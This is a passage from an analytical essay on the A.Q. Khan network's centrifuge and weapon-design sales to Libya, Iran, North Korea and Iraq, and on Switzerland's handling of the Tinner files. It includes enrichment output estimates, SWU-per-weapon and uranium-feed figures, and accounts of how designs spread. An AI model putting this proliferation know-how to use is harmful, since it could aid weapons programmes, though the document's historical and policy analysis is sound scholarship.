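The full order of 10,000 L-2s, the agency's name for the P-2, could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for about ten weapons a year. Analysts commonly rate the L-2 at about 5 separative work units (SWU) a year, which gives 50,000 SWU for the full order. Making about 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium, enough for one weapon, takes roughly 5,000 SWU.

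New operators often get much less from a centrifuge than its rated output. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, a 2012 analysis, calculated that Iran's IR-1 centrifuges, which descend from the P-1, were each delivering only about 0.64 SWU a year. The table applies that figure to Libya's L-1s, and to the L-2s as a pessimistic case.

| Equipment | Machines | SWU per machine a year | Weapons' worth of material |
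|---|---|---|---|
| L-1s that arrived assembled | 20 | 0.64 | One in about 390 years |
| The same, plus all 200 L-1 sets | 220 | 0.64 | One in about 35 years |
| L-2 order at the usual rating | 10,000 | 5 | Ten a year |
| L-2 order at the IR-1's output | 10,000 | 0.64 | About 1.3 a year |

Even if the L-2s had performed as badly as Iran's IR-1s, Libya would have had a plant able to support a small arsenal. Albright called the procurement "a major intelligence failure and a major failure of export controls", as Zawya (2004) reported a month after Libya's announcement. According to the same report, the programme lacked many important components and was still a long way from a bomb.

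Libya's worst gap was in rotors. It had the makings of thousands of centrifuge casings but lacked the rotors that spin inside them. The network supplied two sample rotor assemblies, according to a photograph caption in the Institute for Science and International Security's *P2 Rotor Assembly*. These were presumably in the two L-2 centrifuges that reached Libya in September 2000. But Tradefin had already failed to make the part in South Africa, and Libya's own machine workshop, which it bought through the network in late 2001, was unlikely to do better soon.

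Libya also lacked enough gas for the machines. It imported about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride in 2000 and 2001, about a quarter of the roughly eight tonnes needed to produce enriched uranium for one bomb, on the usual assumptions about waste. It had discussed buying 20 tonnes, enough for two or three bombs. Running the whole order of L-2 centrifuges at its rated output would have used about 80 tonnes a year.

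Libya had bought 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981, enough to feed the enrichment plant for decades, but it had no way to turn the concentrate into gas. In 1986 it had acquired a modular conversion plant from a Japanese company, but this was designed to make other uranium compounds, and Libya only partly assembled it and never ran it.

Finally, Libya was short of engineers. The official who turned Khan down in 1984 had said so, and little seems to have changed afterwards, since Libya took three years to test one ready-made L-1. Inspectors who later visited Libya's military workshops and research institutes judged them unsuited to making weapon components, and found no sign that anyone had used the weapon design documents the network supplied.

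Khan's help had therefore not brought Libya meaningfully closer to a bomb by 2003. It did give the country a working centrifuge, which a decade with the foreign expert had not. It is impossible to know whether the L-2 order would eventually have produced a plant, because Libya gave up the programme one year after the large deliveries began. The network would have had to find someone who could make 10,000 rotors, and Libya would have had to build a conversion plant or find a willing supplier of gas. This would probably have taken most of another decade.

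### What Iran bought

Much of what has been written about the start of Iran's dealings with Khan is suspicion. Laufer lists a suspected secret agreement between Iran and Pakistan on peaceful nuclear cooperation in 1986 or 1987, under which at least six Iranians would train in Pakistan. He also lists suspected visits by Khan to the Bushehr reactor site in February 1986 and January 1987, but nobody has established what Khan did there.

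The 1987 offer is better documented, because Iran later showed inspectors a one-page record of it. Laufer writes that the package included help with casting uranium metal, a step in making a weapon's core, and that reports of its price range from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. He also writes that Khan is believed to have agreed to help Iran build a cascade of 50,000 P-1s. That would have been five times Libya's order and far more than Iran is known to have received. The figure may be the number Iran hoped to build from the designs, rather than the number Khan agreed to deliver.

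Pakistan's government concedes that P-1 components and sub-assemblies went to Iran between 1989 and 1991 but denies any later transfers. Tahir's account of shipping two containers of used centrifuges in 1994 or 1995 contradicts this. Laufer puts the total through 1995 at more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies. If most of these were single parts, and a P-1 has about as many parts as a P-2, they were enough for only about 20 machines. Sub-assemblies would have made more machines, but either way Iran bought far too little for an enrichment plant, though enough to learn from.

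Sources disagree about how much P-2 equipment was among the goods. Laufer says Tahir's containers are suspected to have held P-2 components, but the Malaysian police quoted Tahir as describing only used centrifuges, and the machines KRL had to spare were P-1s. Iran told the IAEA that it received P-2 drawings in the mid-1990s but no P-2 machines. Kerr (2004), in *Pakistan Aided Iran With Centrifuge Technology*, quotes President George W. Bush saying that Khan's associates gave Iran, Libya and North Korea designs for both the older and the more advanced models, along with components and "in some cases" complete centrifuges. Bush did not say which country got which items, so his statement is compatible with Iran's. There is good evidence that Iran received P-2 drawings, but the claim that it also received P-2 hardware remains an allegation.

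Iran built its industry on these designs. Its first production model was the IR-1. The later IR-2m draws on the P-2 but uses carbon fibre instead of the maraging steel that Tradefin had been unable to work with. The P-1 was already obsolete by European standards when Khan sold it. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* puts the output of URENCO's early aluminium and steel machines at 1 SWU a year or less, while its carbon-fibre models were approaching 100 by 2004.

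Iran made up for weak centrifuges by running thousands of them. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimates that it ran an average of about 7,250 IR-1s between October 2011 and February 2012. Their combined output was equivalent to about 4,656 SWU a year, slightly less than one weapon's worth if Iran had been enriching to weapons grade. Iran was making low-enriched uranium, but the calculation shows that a country could build a plausible route to a bomb from a design that Europe had abandoned decades earlier.

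But Iran did not enrich uranium in a cascade until 2006, nineteen years after Khan's offer. Pakistan first enriched uranium twenty months after Khan's laboratory was founded. Diplomacy accounts for part of the difference. Iran suspended much of its enrichment work between late 2003 and early 2006 while it negotiated with European governments, but even without that period it took about sixteen years.

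### Iran's programme since the 2025 bombing

By June 2025 Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 full-sized cascades, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). They were in three plants, two at Natanz and one at Fordow, and included IR-1s, IR-2ms and the later IR-4s and IR-6s. Israel attacked the programme on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June.

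The agency has had to judge the damage from satellite images. It found signs of direct hits on the underground halls of the main Natanz plant. Bombs destroyed the above-ground part of the smaller Natanz plant and badly damaged the underground part. The agency expects "very significant damage" at Fordow, which is also underground. The attacks also hit workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan where Iran made centrifuges or their parts.

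The most important uncertainty concerns uranium that Iran had already enriched. When the bombing began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent uranium-235, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. The IAEA's yardstick for one weapon is about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and this stock contained about 265, enough for ten weapons after further enrichment. Iran had already done nearly all the separative work needed to reach weapons grade, so a small number of surviving centrifuges could do the rest.

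The 440.9 kilograms is an estimate of Iran's stock on 13 June 2025, though press reports often describe it as current. In June 2026 the IAEA told its members that it could not give any information on the stock's present size, composition or whereabouts, or say whether Iran had stopped enriching. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported in February that the agency and Western governments believed most of the stock was intact. Satellite images at about that time showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of the material. The vehicles could have been there for repairs, to remove uranium or to bury it more securely.

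Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in July 2025. Iran and the agency agreed on a procedure for new inspections in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and satellite images from early March showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz. Iranian officials had said after the first bombing that the damage had stopped enrichment in the country, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. That is plausible for the three bombed plants, but inspectors have not been able to confirm it.

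There is also a fourth plant, which inspectors have never seen. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency that it intended to set up an enrichment facility at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day but cancelled when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) covers the agency's latest report to members, dated 13 November 2026, in which the agency said it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, and Iran says the plant was attacked. It may have been little more than an empty hall when Iran declared it.

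In the same month Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites, and reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to resume safeguards when conditions allowed. Since June 2025 it has admitted inspectors only to the Bushehr power station, most recently in September, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). At the agency's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Francois Murphy of Reuters reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

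Iran's centrifuges would be hard to count even if it let inspectors back. Inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and assemble them in February 2021, and the agency has said it can never restore its knowledge of how many Iran has produced since then. Iran could have unrecorded machines in storage. In the 1990s it depended on a foreign network for samples and drawings, so seizing a shipment could have hurt its programme. Iran now makes its own machines, and although bombing can set the programme back, it can't remove what Iran learned from the P-1.

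### North Korea and the missile connection

Pakistan and North Korea began cooperating on missiles in 1992. Khan's laboratory, KRL, worked on missiles as well as enrichment, and it adapted the No Dong missile into Pakistan's Ghauri with North Korean help. Laufer writes that Khan visited North Korea at least 13 times before his confession. He travelled with military staff from KRL, whose defence programmes were exempt from normal export controls, so he could have carried centrifuge parts out of the country without the usual paperwork.

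People still dispute whether Pakistan paid North Korea for missiles with enrichment technology. Pakistan was running out of foreign currency in 1996, which would have made barter attractive, and official visits between the two countries became more frequent afterwards. In the summer of 2001, American satellites saw missile components being loaded onto a Pakistani cargo plane near Pyongyang. Intelligence agencies assumed the shipment was half of an exchange but had no hard evidence. When the State Department imposed sanctions on KRL in 2003, it cited missile deals and said it had insufficient evidence of nuclear ones.

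Khan has said that there was such a bargain and that the head of the army knew of it, which the general denies. Musharraf wrote in his memoir *In the Line of Fire* (2006) that the government had paid cash for the missiles and that Khan had sent the centrifuges on his own. Each man had an obvious interest in his version, but they agree that centrifuges went to North Korea, and Musharraf had no reason to invent an embarrassing transfer.

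Musharraf said Khan gave North Korea nearly two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, coached its engineers and showed them around secret centrifuge plants. A year earlier, Laufer had listed discarded machines, drawings, technical data and depleted uranium hexafluoride, which engineers can use to test a centrifuge. Pakistan's government says the transfers ended in 2001, but Laufer reports that some believe they continued until 2003. No inspector has seen any of this equipment in North Korea, so the evidence for these transfers comes entirely from Pakistani statements and foreign intelligence.

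There is better physical evidence that North Korea was trying to build P-2s in quantity. In April 2003 German authorities stopped a ship in the Suez Canal that was carrying a large cargo of strong aluminium tubing to North Korea. The tubing came in sizes that suited the P-2's outer casing, and North Korea would not have needed so much of it to maintain only a few sample machines.

North Korea may also have become a supplier to the network. In 2004 evidence emerged that the uranium hexafluoride in Libya had come from North Korea, though some investigators still suspected Pakistan. The IAEA compared impurities in the gas with samples in historical databases and found no match, but it traced the cylinders' route. If the gas was North Korean, technology that leaked from Pakistan to one customer was helping to supply another within a few years.

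In November 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a modern hall of about 2,000 centrifuges at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. His hosts said the machines produced 8,000 SWU a year and made fuel for a reactor. He could not check either statement, but the claimed output is 4 SWU per machine a year, close to the usual rating for a P-2 and well above what Iran was getting from the IR-1. At that rate the hall could have made material for one or two weapons a year.

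Libya and North Korea thus started with roughly the same number of assembled centrifuges. Libya also had parts for 200 more and had contracted the network to make a million components, but it never completed a cascade. North Korea had engineers who could copy a sample centrifuge, and it had an enrichment plant within about a decade.

North Korea has since built several more halls. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* describes an IAEA report of 28 August 2026 that identified a second enrichment building at Yongbyon. The agency matched photographs of Kim Jong Un's visit in June with satellite images of the construction, and estimated that the building could hold up to 28 cascades. An annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, seems to have started operating in January. On 18 November the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that North Korea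 had added another extension to the original Yongbyon plant, with the extension's exterior complete by late October, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists estimated in March 2026 that North Korea had about 60 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. It is unknown how many contain enriched uranium. North Korea also makes plutonium in a small reactor at Yongbyon, which was probably still running in November.

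### Iraq's caution

Khan also approached Iraq. A memo that inspectors later found there dates his offer to late 1990, soon after Iraq invaded Kuwait. According to Laufer, Khan offered a bomb design and promised to route material for an enrichment programme from Western Europe to Iraq through a company he owned in Dubai. The memo proposed a meeting with an intermediary in Greece.

Some Iraqi officials may have wanted to know more about the offer before they committed themselves, although Iraq is usually said to have rejected it because it suspected a sting. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Khan's First Customers* lists a document described as "Document Showing Iraq's Interest in Nuclear Weapon Design", which suggests such interest. Investigators know of no contact after war began in January 1991, and they never settled whether the memo was authentic.

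Iraq could be cautious because it already had centrifuge help. The German company H+H had introduced it to German centrifuge experts, and *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* concludes that these experts transformed the programme. It estimates that if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, Iraq would probably have had plants by the mid-1990s that could make enough material for several weapons a year. That forecast assumes that Iraq would have built and run thousands of machines without serious trouble, which neither Libya nor Iran managed in the time available. Iraq's experience still suggests that Khan was not the only possible source, and that experienced people could be more useful to a buyer than parts.

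### How much time the help saved

R. Scott Kemp, a specialist in centrifuge technology, doubts that this kind of help is decisive. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he reviewed how twenty countries developed centrifuges and argued that a small team can build a basic one with modest equipment and little foreign help. If he is right, a determined Iran or North Korea would have built centrifuges without Khan, and governments should worry more about why states want the bomb than about who sells them parts.

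In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He argues that weapons programmes in states with weak institutions tend to be slow because their rulers interfere with the scientists and undermine professional standards. Foreign technology does not solve this problem, since a badly run organisation will also make poor use of good drawings. Hymans treats Iraq as a leading example, so he would expect the German experts to have achieved less than the forecast above assumes.

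Libya's case fits Hymans's argument better than Kemp's. Between 1986 and 2003 its leaders repeatedly changed which agencies ran the nuclear programme, and then could not find their records. But Libya had also spent about ten years trying to develop its own centrifuge with an expert's help, and failed. A small team may be enough in a country with a good pool of engineers, which Libya lacked.

In 1964 Union Carbide, which ran the American enrichment plants, estimated how long three classes of country would need to build a centrifuge plant, according to an account by the National Security Archive. The most capable class would take eight years, or five with some technical knowledge of American work. The next would take nine years, or seven with such knowledge and some imported equipment. The weakest could not build one alone, but could do so in about nine years with advisers, technical knowledge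 and imported equipment. By this rough estimate, such help saves a capable country two or three years and lets a weak one build a plant it otherwise could not.

These forecasts fit what happened fairly well, even though almost nobody had yet used the technology on a large scale. Kemp would reply that better machine tools have since made the work easier. Still, Libya looks like a country in the weakest class. It had the knowledge and the imports but little of the advice, and eight years after returning to the network it was still far from having a working plant.

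It is harder to estimate how much time the help saved Iran. Iran took nineteen years from Khan's offer to its first cascade, about twice as long as Union Carbide thought a moderately capable country would need without help. Kemp's argument could explain this if the foreign designs gave Iran little it could not have found out for itself. Hymans's could explain it if poor management wasted the designs' value. But Iran's slow progress with help is not evidence that it would have been as quick without it. Its engineers had a machine they knew could work, so they could concentrate on making it instead of choosing among designs. A reasonable guess is that the help saved two to five years. The figure would be higher if Iran in the late 1980s, at the end of a long war with Iraq, was closer in capability to Libya than to Pakistan.

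North Korea probably gained a similar number of years and made better use of them. It already had plutonium, which it used in its first test in 2006, so its first bomb did not depend on Khan's help. Enrichment gave it a second source of bomb material that is much easier to hide. Satellites can detect a reactor's heat, but a centrifuge hall looks like any other industrial building. Independent analysts learned what was inside the one at Yongbyon only when North Korea invited Hecker to see it.

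## Weapon designs and centrifuge plans in electronic form

Khan's customers bought instructions as well as machines. In late 2001 or early 2002, the network supplied Libya with documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. Libya gave the documents to inspectors in December 2003, and the documents went to the United States under IAEA seal the next month.

Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, identifies the weapon as a Chinese missile warhead tested in 1966. Pakistan had obtained the design from China in the early 1980s for its own programme. The IAEA did not name a country in its 2008 report but said interviews and information from Pakistan had revealed the likely origin of most of the sensitive material.

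Albright thinks Khan offered the design as an incentive to buy centrifuges, which cost far more, and that he chose this one because nothing in it obviously pointed to Pakistan. Libya had probably ordered its centrifuges by the time the documents arrived, so the documents may have been a bonus for a large customer. Inspectors found that Libya lacked the means to use the documents.

### The files at the Tinners' homes

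Swiss police found a more advanced design among the papers of the Tinners, the engineers who had worked on Libya's centrifuge order. They searched the family's homes in November 2004 and seized more than 1,000 megabytes of computer files, which Albright says were encrypted and hard to decipher. Swiss prosecutors asked IAEA experts to assess the technical papers, but the experts did not recognise weapon plans among them until spring 2006.

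The plans were a small part of what the police had taken. Witnesses put them at 30 to 40 digital files, or 200 to 220 pages, according to *Affaire Tinner* (2009), a report by the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the Swiss parliamentary body that oversees the intelligence services. American officials told the Swiss in September 2006 that Khan had arranged for these plans from Pakistan's weapons programme to be digitised, and that the Tinners had brought copies into Switzerland. A month later the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that plans for both centrifuges and weapons could fit on a single CD-ROM.

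By then the originals of the seized data had remained in the Tinners' homes for almost two years after the first search. When officials realised this, they sent the police back on 27 October 2006. The second search multiplied the volume of material, but much of it was copies of documents the police already had.

American agents may have had the files before the Swiss did. The Swiss justice minister wrote in 2007 that six American agents had visited the Tinners in June 2003, recruited Marco Tinner and copied all the electronic data. Albright believes the Tinners never told the CIA about the weapon designs and that the US government learned of the designs from the IAEA in 2006. Both accounts can be true if the Americans copied files that they could not decrypt or did not read closely.

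### Switzerland destroys its copies, then finds more

In November 2006 the United States offered to store the weapon plans and let Swiss investigators consult them, much as it was already storing Libya's. The Swiss cabinet never considered the offer. On 14 November 2007 it secretly ordered the destruction of everything the police had taken from the Tinners, including business records.

The justice ministry argued that sorting the weapon plans from the rest would take too much work and might miss something. It also repeated an American warning that the enrichment papers could help someone make a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The second argument was poor because, as Swiss government experts noted, enrichment would not make such a bomb more effective and would require a plant costing several hundred million francs.

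IAEA experts supervised the destruction. They asked the Swiss to destroy the weapon and enrichment papers first and to keep the rest while the experts searched it for unidentified members of the network. The cabinet gave them until the end of May 2008. The experts chose about 20 binders to study, and the Swiss destroyed the other papers in February and these binders in June.

The Swiss cabinet's official reason for destroying the plans was to keep them from terrorists. A diplomat quoted in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* said that a country able to protect so many numbered bank accounts could "guard a few CDs", and suspected that the Swiss wanted to hide the Tinner family's work for Western intelligence. The parliamentary delegation also thought that better security would have been enough. It pointed out that prosecutors could not guarantee they had seized every copy the family had.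 If other copies existed, the cabinet had destroyed evidence that might have led to them. But the loss was probably limited, because IAEA experts had examined the papers several times.

On 16 December 2008 a prosecutor found 39 forgotten binders in his own office's archive. The Commissions de gestion des Chambres fédérales' *Rapport annuel 2009* (2010) states that in 2006 the federal police had copied their final report and its annexes for their own use and offered the prosecutors a spare set. An administrator accepted it without telling the prosecutor on the case, and the office archived the binders because it had no room for them. They contained 103 pages of weapon plans, or 58 without duplicates. Copies of other case papers had also survived in the courts.

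Switzerland lost track of paper copies that its own officials had made, despite having a cabinet order, international supervisors, and a project team that included the attorney general and the head of the federal police. Finding digital copies that smugglers had hidden abroad would have been much harder.

The IAEA declined to take the rediscovered plans and advised that destroying them was the surest way to keep anyone from seeing them again. The Swiss government waited until the Tinners' court cases were over. TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that it then destroyed all the copies except a few enrichment papers, which the IAEA had asked for. The government announced this in March 2013, according to the Swiss Parliament's *Fall Tinner*, a list of official documents on the case.

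The centrifuge plans had a different legal status from the weapon designs. The IAEA advised that a non-nuclear-weapon state should keep weapon documents only for a limited purpose, such as a prosecution, and under strict control. But no treaty barred Switzerland from holding centrifuge plans, and Swiss law let any resident or company own them, regulating only their export. The cabinet kept the plans from the investigating magistrate for months, although he could legally have owned a set as a private citizen. Centrifuge plans were arguably more useful than weapon designs to a state starting from nothing, which would need bomb material before it could use a design.

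### Were the designs complete, and did anyone buy them?

Albright argues that the Tinners were unlikely to have had the designs unless they had sold them or intended to sell them for Khan. He notes that a smaller warhead would have suited Iran and North Korea, which were both struggling to make one that fit on their missiles. That need is a motive for a sale, but it isn't evidence that one took place. Crail was unsure whether either country had received the design.

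There is better evidence that other copies existed. A senior IAEA official told Albright he doubted that the Tinners were the only recipients. Crail cites reports that investigators had found the same design in Bangkok and several other cities, on computers linked to the network. The IAEA's 2008 report says that several members of the network had access to substantial information on making a weapon, some of it more recent than a related document that inspectors had found in Iran. Iran therefore had some information of this kind, but not necessarily the newer material.

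Pakistan's foreign ministry said in June 2008 that no foreigner had access to its nuclear designs. By Albright's account, Pakistani officials had been shocked when the IAEA told them about the files, because they realised the designs must have come from their own arsenal. Swissinfo's *Pakistani nuclear expert denies supplying plans* reports that Khan told a Zurich newspaper he had nothing to do with the Tinners' plans. Arms Control Wonk's *Swiss Shred Tinner Docs; Khan Talks* (2008) quotes his earlier claim to Kyodo News that the destroyed papers would have helped prove his innocence, because they showed that suppliers in Switzerland, Germany and South Africa already had "complete details on nuclear weapons". If Khan was telling the truth, the designs had spread further than the Swiss case suggests.

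An IAEA expert who examined the rediscovered pages in 2009 said they did not contain all the information needed to build a weapon. But he had only 58 distinct pages, and witnesses remembered more than 200. Even allowing for duplicates, the destroyed files may have been more complete.

In Arms Control Wonk's *Pakistani Design In Switzerland* (2008), nuclear weapons specialist Jeffrey Lewis questioned press claims that the newer weapon was much more powerful than the Chinese one. He also wrote that a state with no testing experience might not be able to trust a design it had received. He noted that North Korea had run into trouble when it tried to go straight to a weapon small enough to use.

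### Why files are harder to recover than centrifuges

The IAEA wrote in paragraph 38 of its 2008 report on Libya that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination". This included centrifuge plans and, "more disturbing", information on weapon design.

Libya no longer had its centrifuges once it handed them over, and inspectors could count the machines and compare them with shipping papers and payments. Inspectors could also seal Libya's weapon documents, but that could not rule out a scan of them in Dubai or Bangkok. The network also kept the originals, so it could supply a second customer at no greater cost than the first. A seller can do the same with any digital file, including an AI model's weights.

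Missing physical records can be easier to detect than copied computer files, because copying a file can leave no trace on the original. In an older purchase, made through a different middleman in the mid to late 1980s, Libya acquired designs for several nuclear facilities, including a pilot plant for separating plutonium. The designs were on microfiche, sheets of film carrying tiny photographs of pages. Inspectors who examined the two boxes of microfiche in 2006 noticed that the box numbers were not consecutive and concluded that other boxes could be missing. They also identified some of the engineering companies involved and interviewed engineers, who had known that the work was secret but not who the customer was.

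Electronic drawings are also easier to use, because an engineer can correct them and send them to a workshop in another country within minutes. Urs Tinner evidently understood the risk when he collected the drawings from the Malaysian factory and took its hard disk with him. His precautions protected the network's secrecy and business, but after the network collapsed, nobody had a similar interest in controlling the copies.

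### Why the plans did not produce a weapon

No state is known to have built a bomb from the network's designs. Libya's programme had produced no enriched uranium, and the country had no workshop that could make weapon parts. Its engineers also lacked practical experience, which some scholars consider as important as the documents.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, made the fullest case for this view, using the historical record and designers' recollections. They argue that tacit knowledge resides in people, so nobody can store it in a file or send it by post. In The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the wartime American laboratory, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory eventually needed several thousand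 staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if the existing designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". A state that wanted them again would have to rediscover much of the work, even with the old documents.

Dennis describes further cases in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal. The Soviet Union had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a spy inside the American project, and still took four years to build a bomb. But much of that time went into creating a nuclear industry, so missing skill alone does not explain the delay. The Livermore laboratory, founded by the United States in 1952, is a better test. Its designers had American materials and access to everything Los Alamos had written down, and their first two devices failed. But they were attempting new designs, and might have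 done better copying an old one.

Pakistan's own experience is closer to what Khan's customers faced. Dennis cites press reports that China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. He thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's work, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the device. That is hard to establish, since nobody knows how long they would have taken without China's help. Within about four years, American intelligence was receiving reports of a finished Pakistani weapon.

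Sceptics of the tacit-knowledge argument can cite the American "Nth Country Experiment", the subject of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing of weapons work to design a bomb from unclassified sources and, as the title indicates, they succeeded. If newcomers can do this without stolen plans, secrecy about basic designs offers limited protection. But the experiment required only a credible design, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument also concerns the skill needed to turn a design into a weapon.

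Dennis takes a more moderate position than MacKenzie and Spinardi. He expects a programme without tacit knowledge to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but not to stop. Iran's experience with centrifuges supports this view. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how Iranian machines kept destroying themselves although the engineers had ample information on how to build them. The cause was a small lapse in how technicians handled parts during assembly. The Iranians had no written warning about it but worked it out by trial and error, which probably delayed them by weeks.

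Carrigan also finds that successful nuclear states almost never recruit foreigners for significant work and instead train their own scientists, often by sending the first generation abroad. Khan gained his skills that way, and a state holding his files could spend years training people to use them. Dennis adds that skills once limited to a few experts can become standard and be built into equipment that anyone can buy. If that happens with the precision work in a weapons programme, the plans Libya could not use in 2002 may be more useful to a later buyer.

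## Who in Pakistan knew, and how the network was exposed

The centrifuge plans and weapon designs that Khan sold came from a programme under heavy army guard. Pakistan's government has maintained since 2004 that he sold them for his own profit, without the knowledge of his military or civilian superiors. Some analysts think instead that Pakistan's leaders used him to carry out a policy they could later deny. *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* (2009), which reproduces a chapter of a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, takes a middle position, in which official involvement varied from customer to customer. The evidence fits that position best, though much of it comes from people with something to hide.

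### What Khan and the intelligence service said

On 10 December 2003 a Pakistani newspaper reported that the ISI, the country's main intelligence service, had arrested managers from KRL on suspicion of helping Iran. Khan wrote a letter to his wife the same day, for safekeeping. According to *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (Pollack 2012), he wrote that he had sent Iran centrifuge drawings and components in the late 1980s because a top general asked him to. He also wrote that another general had taken a $3 million bribe from North Korea, which Khan passed on, and had then told him to supply "some drawings and machines". The letter mentioned Libya without giving details.

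On 4 February 2004, Khan appeared on television and took sole responsibility for what he called "unauthorized proliferation activities". He later said that the military agency in charge of nuclear security had written the statement, and that he had refused to read it until it included the words "in good faith". Pollack notes that Khan has blamed himself, the army and foreigners at different times.

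Neither document is reliable on its own. Khan wrote the letter when he expected arrest, and in it he told his wife how to get his story to friendly journalists. He made the confession in custody and got a pardon for it. But he was at least honest in the letter about his customers, since he admitted to dealing with Libya nine days before Libya's programme became public. Even if he was also right that generals took bribes, they were not carrying out state policy by taking them.

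The ISI's own findings do not support the government's account. In the text published by Fox News, the ISI attributed the first transfers to Iran to a decision by General Imtiaz Ali, defence adviser to Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto. It said that General Mirza Aslam Beg, the army chief, favoured close nuclear cooperation with Iran in return for money for the defence budget. It blamed the transfers to Libya on middlemen in Dubai, who had free access to a flat where Khan kept drawings, including those of the bomb.

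The document looks like an attempt to limit the damage. Ali was dead by the time Khan confessed. The text plays down the value of everything Iran and Libya received, and it leaves out North Korea, the customer with the closest ties to Pakistan's army. Still, the ISI had no obvious reason to invent an order from a prime minister's adviser when its government was insisting there had been no orders.

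### How far officials were involved with each customer

Iran first asked Pakistan for sensitive nuclear technology through official channels in the mid-1980s. General Zia's aides said he told his nuclear managers to "play around" with the Iranians but give them nothing substantial. Iran then turned to Khan's associates and made its first purchase from them in Dubai in 1987. That deal looks more like private business than state policy. *Shopping for Bombs* (Corera, 2006) reports that Khan was not at the meeting and received less than a quarter of the money, and that his European partners seemed to be driving the deal.

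Official attitudes changed after Zia's death in August 1988. Beg, his successor as army chief, wanted an alliance with Iran in defiance of the United States. Two American officials, Robert Oakley and Henry Rowen, say he threatened to give Iran nuclear technology if Washington cut off arms sales. Beg denies authorising any transfer, though he has confirmed that the two countries held serious nuclear talks. Several sources describe a 1991 agreement to trade nuclear technology for Iranian oil. Oakley, then the American ambassador, said that Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif and President Ghulam Ishaq Khan told Iran that Pakistan would not honour it.

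The IISS study found no evidence that anyone clearly directed Khan to supply Iran. It also says the sales grew from 1994, after Beg, Bhutto and Ishaq Khan had left power. That is true of Beg and Ishaq Khan, but Bhutto had returned as prime minister in 1993. It is likely that some senior people encouraged A.Q. Khan, others knew and did nothing, and he took this as permission.

The case for state involvement is strongest with North Korea. The government was openly buying missiles there, and military aircraft carried the cargo. The flights do not show that officials knew about the centrifuges, because the missile trade gave the air force a legitimate reason to be in Pyongyang. But the centrifuge sales served a missile programme the state wanted. Corera says that KRL was competing with Pakistan's atomic energy commission to build missiles, and that officials may have told Khan to do whatever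 it took. He thinks they had "a pretty good idea" of the barter. American officials also raised the matter with Sharif in the late 1990s, so by then his government could hardly claim not to know about it. He promised not to give North Korea nuclear weapons but would promise nothing more.

There is little sign that the state directed the Libyan business, most of which took place outside Pakistan after Khan had lost his laboratory. Albright and Rietz conclude in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that Khan acted without government authority in his dealings with Libya and Iran, and that his dealings with North Korea went beyond what the government had approved. Their conclusion about Iran seems slightly too generous to Beg's circle.

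### A laboratory nobody inspected

Even if no one ordered the sales, Pakistan's leaders had made them easy. KRL had import and export privileges that no other organisation in the country had. Breivik and Toft write that KRL could use cargo planes and that customs officers inspected nothing it sent or received. Under Zia, only the president could question what was in its shipments. The guards at KRL reported to Khan, and their job was to keep foreign spies out. Many were officers at or near retirement, who could expect money and privileges for as long as Khan thought them useful.

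Pakistan needed these arrangements to buy a centrifuge plant in secret, which would have been impossible if every official had been free to ask what was in a crate. They also meant that an exporter exempt from inspection did not need accomplices in the customs service, which weakens a common objection to the official account, that so much equipment could not have left the country unnoticed.

The nuclear brochures that KRL displayed at the Karachi arms fair are harder to reconcile with the official account. Staff at its stand told visitors that the government had approved everything on offer for export. Pakistani intelligence later called the brochures fakes, but Breivik and Toft find this unconvincing because the government itself had advertised nuclear equipment for export.

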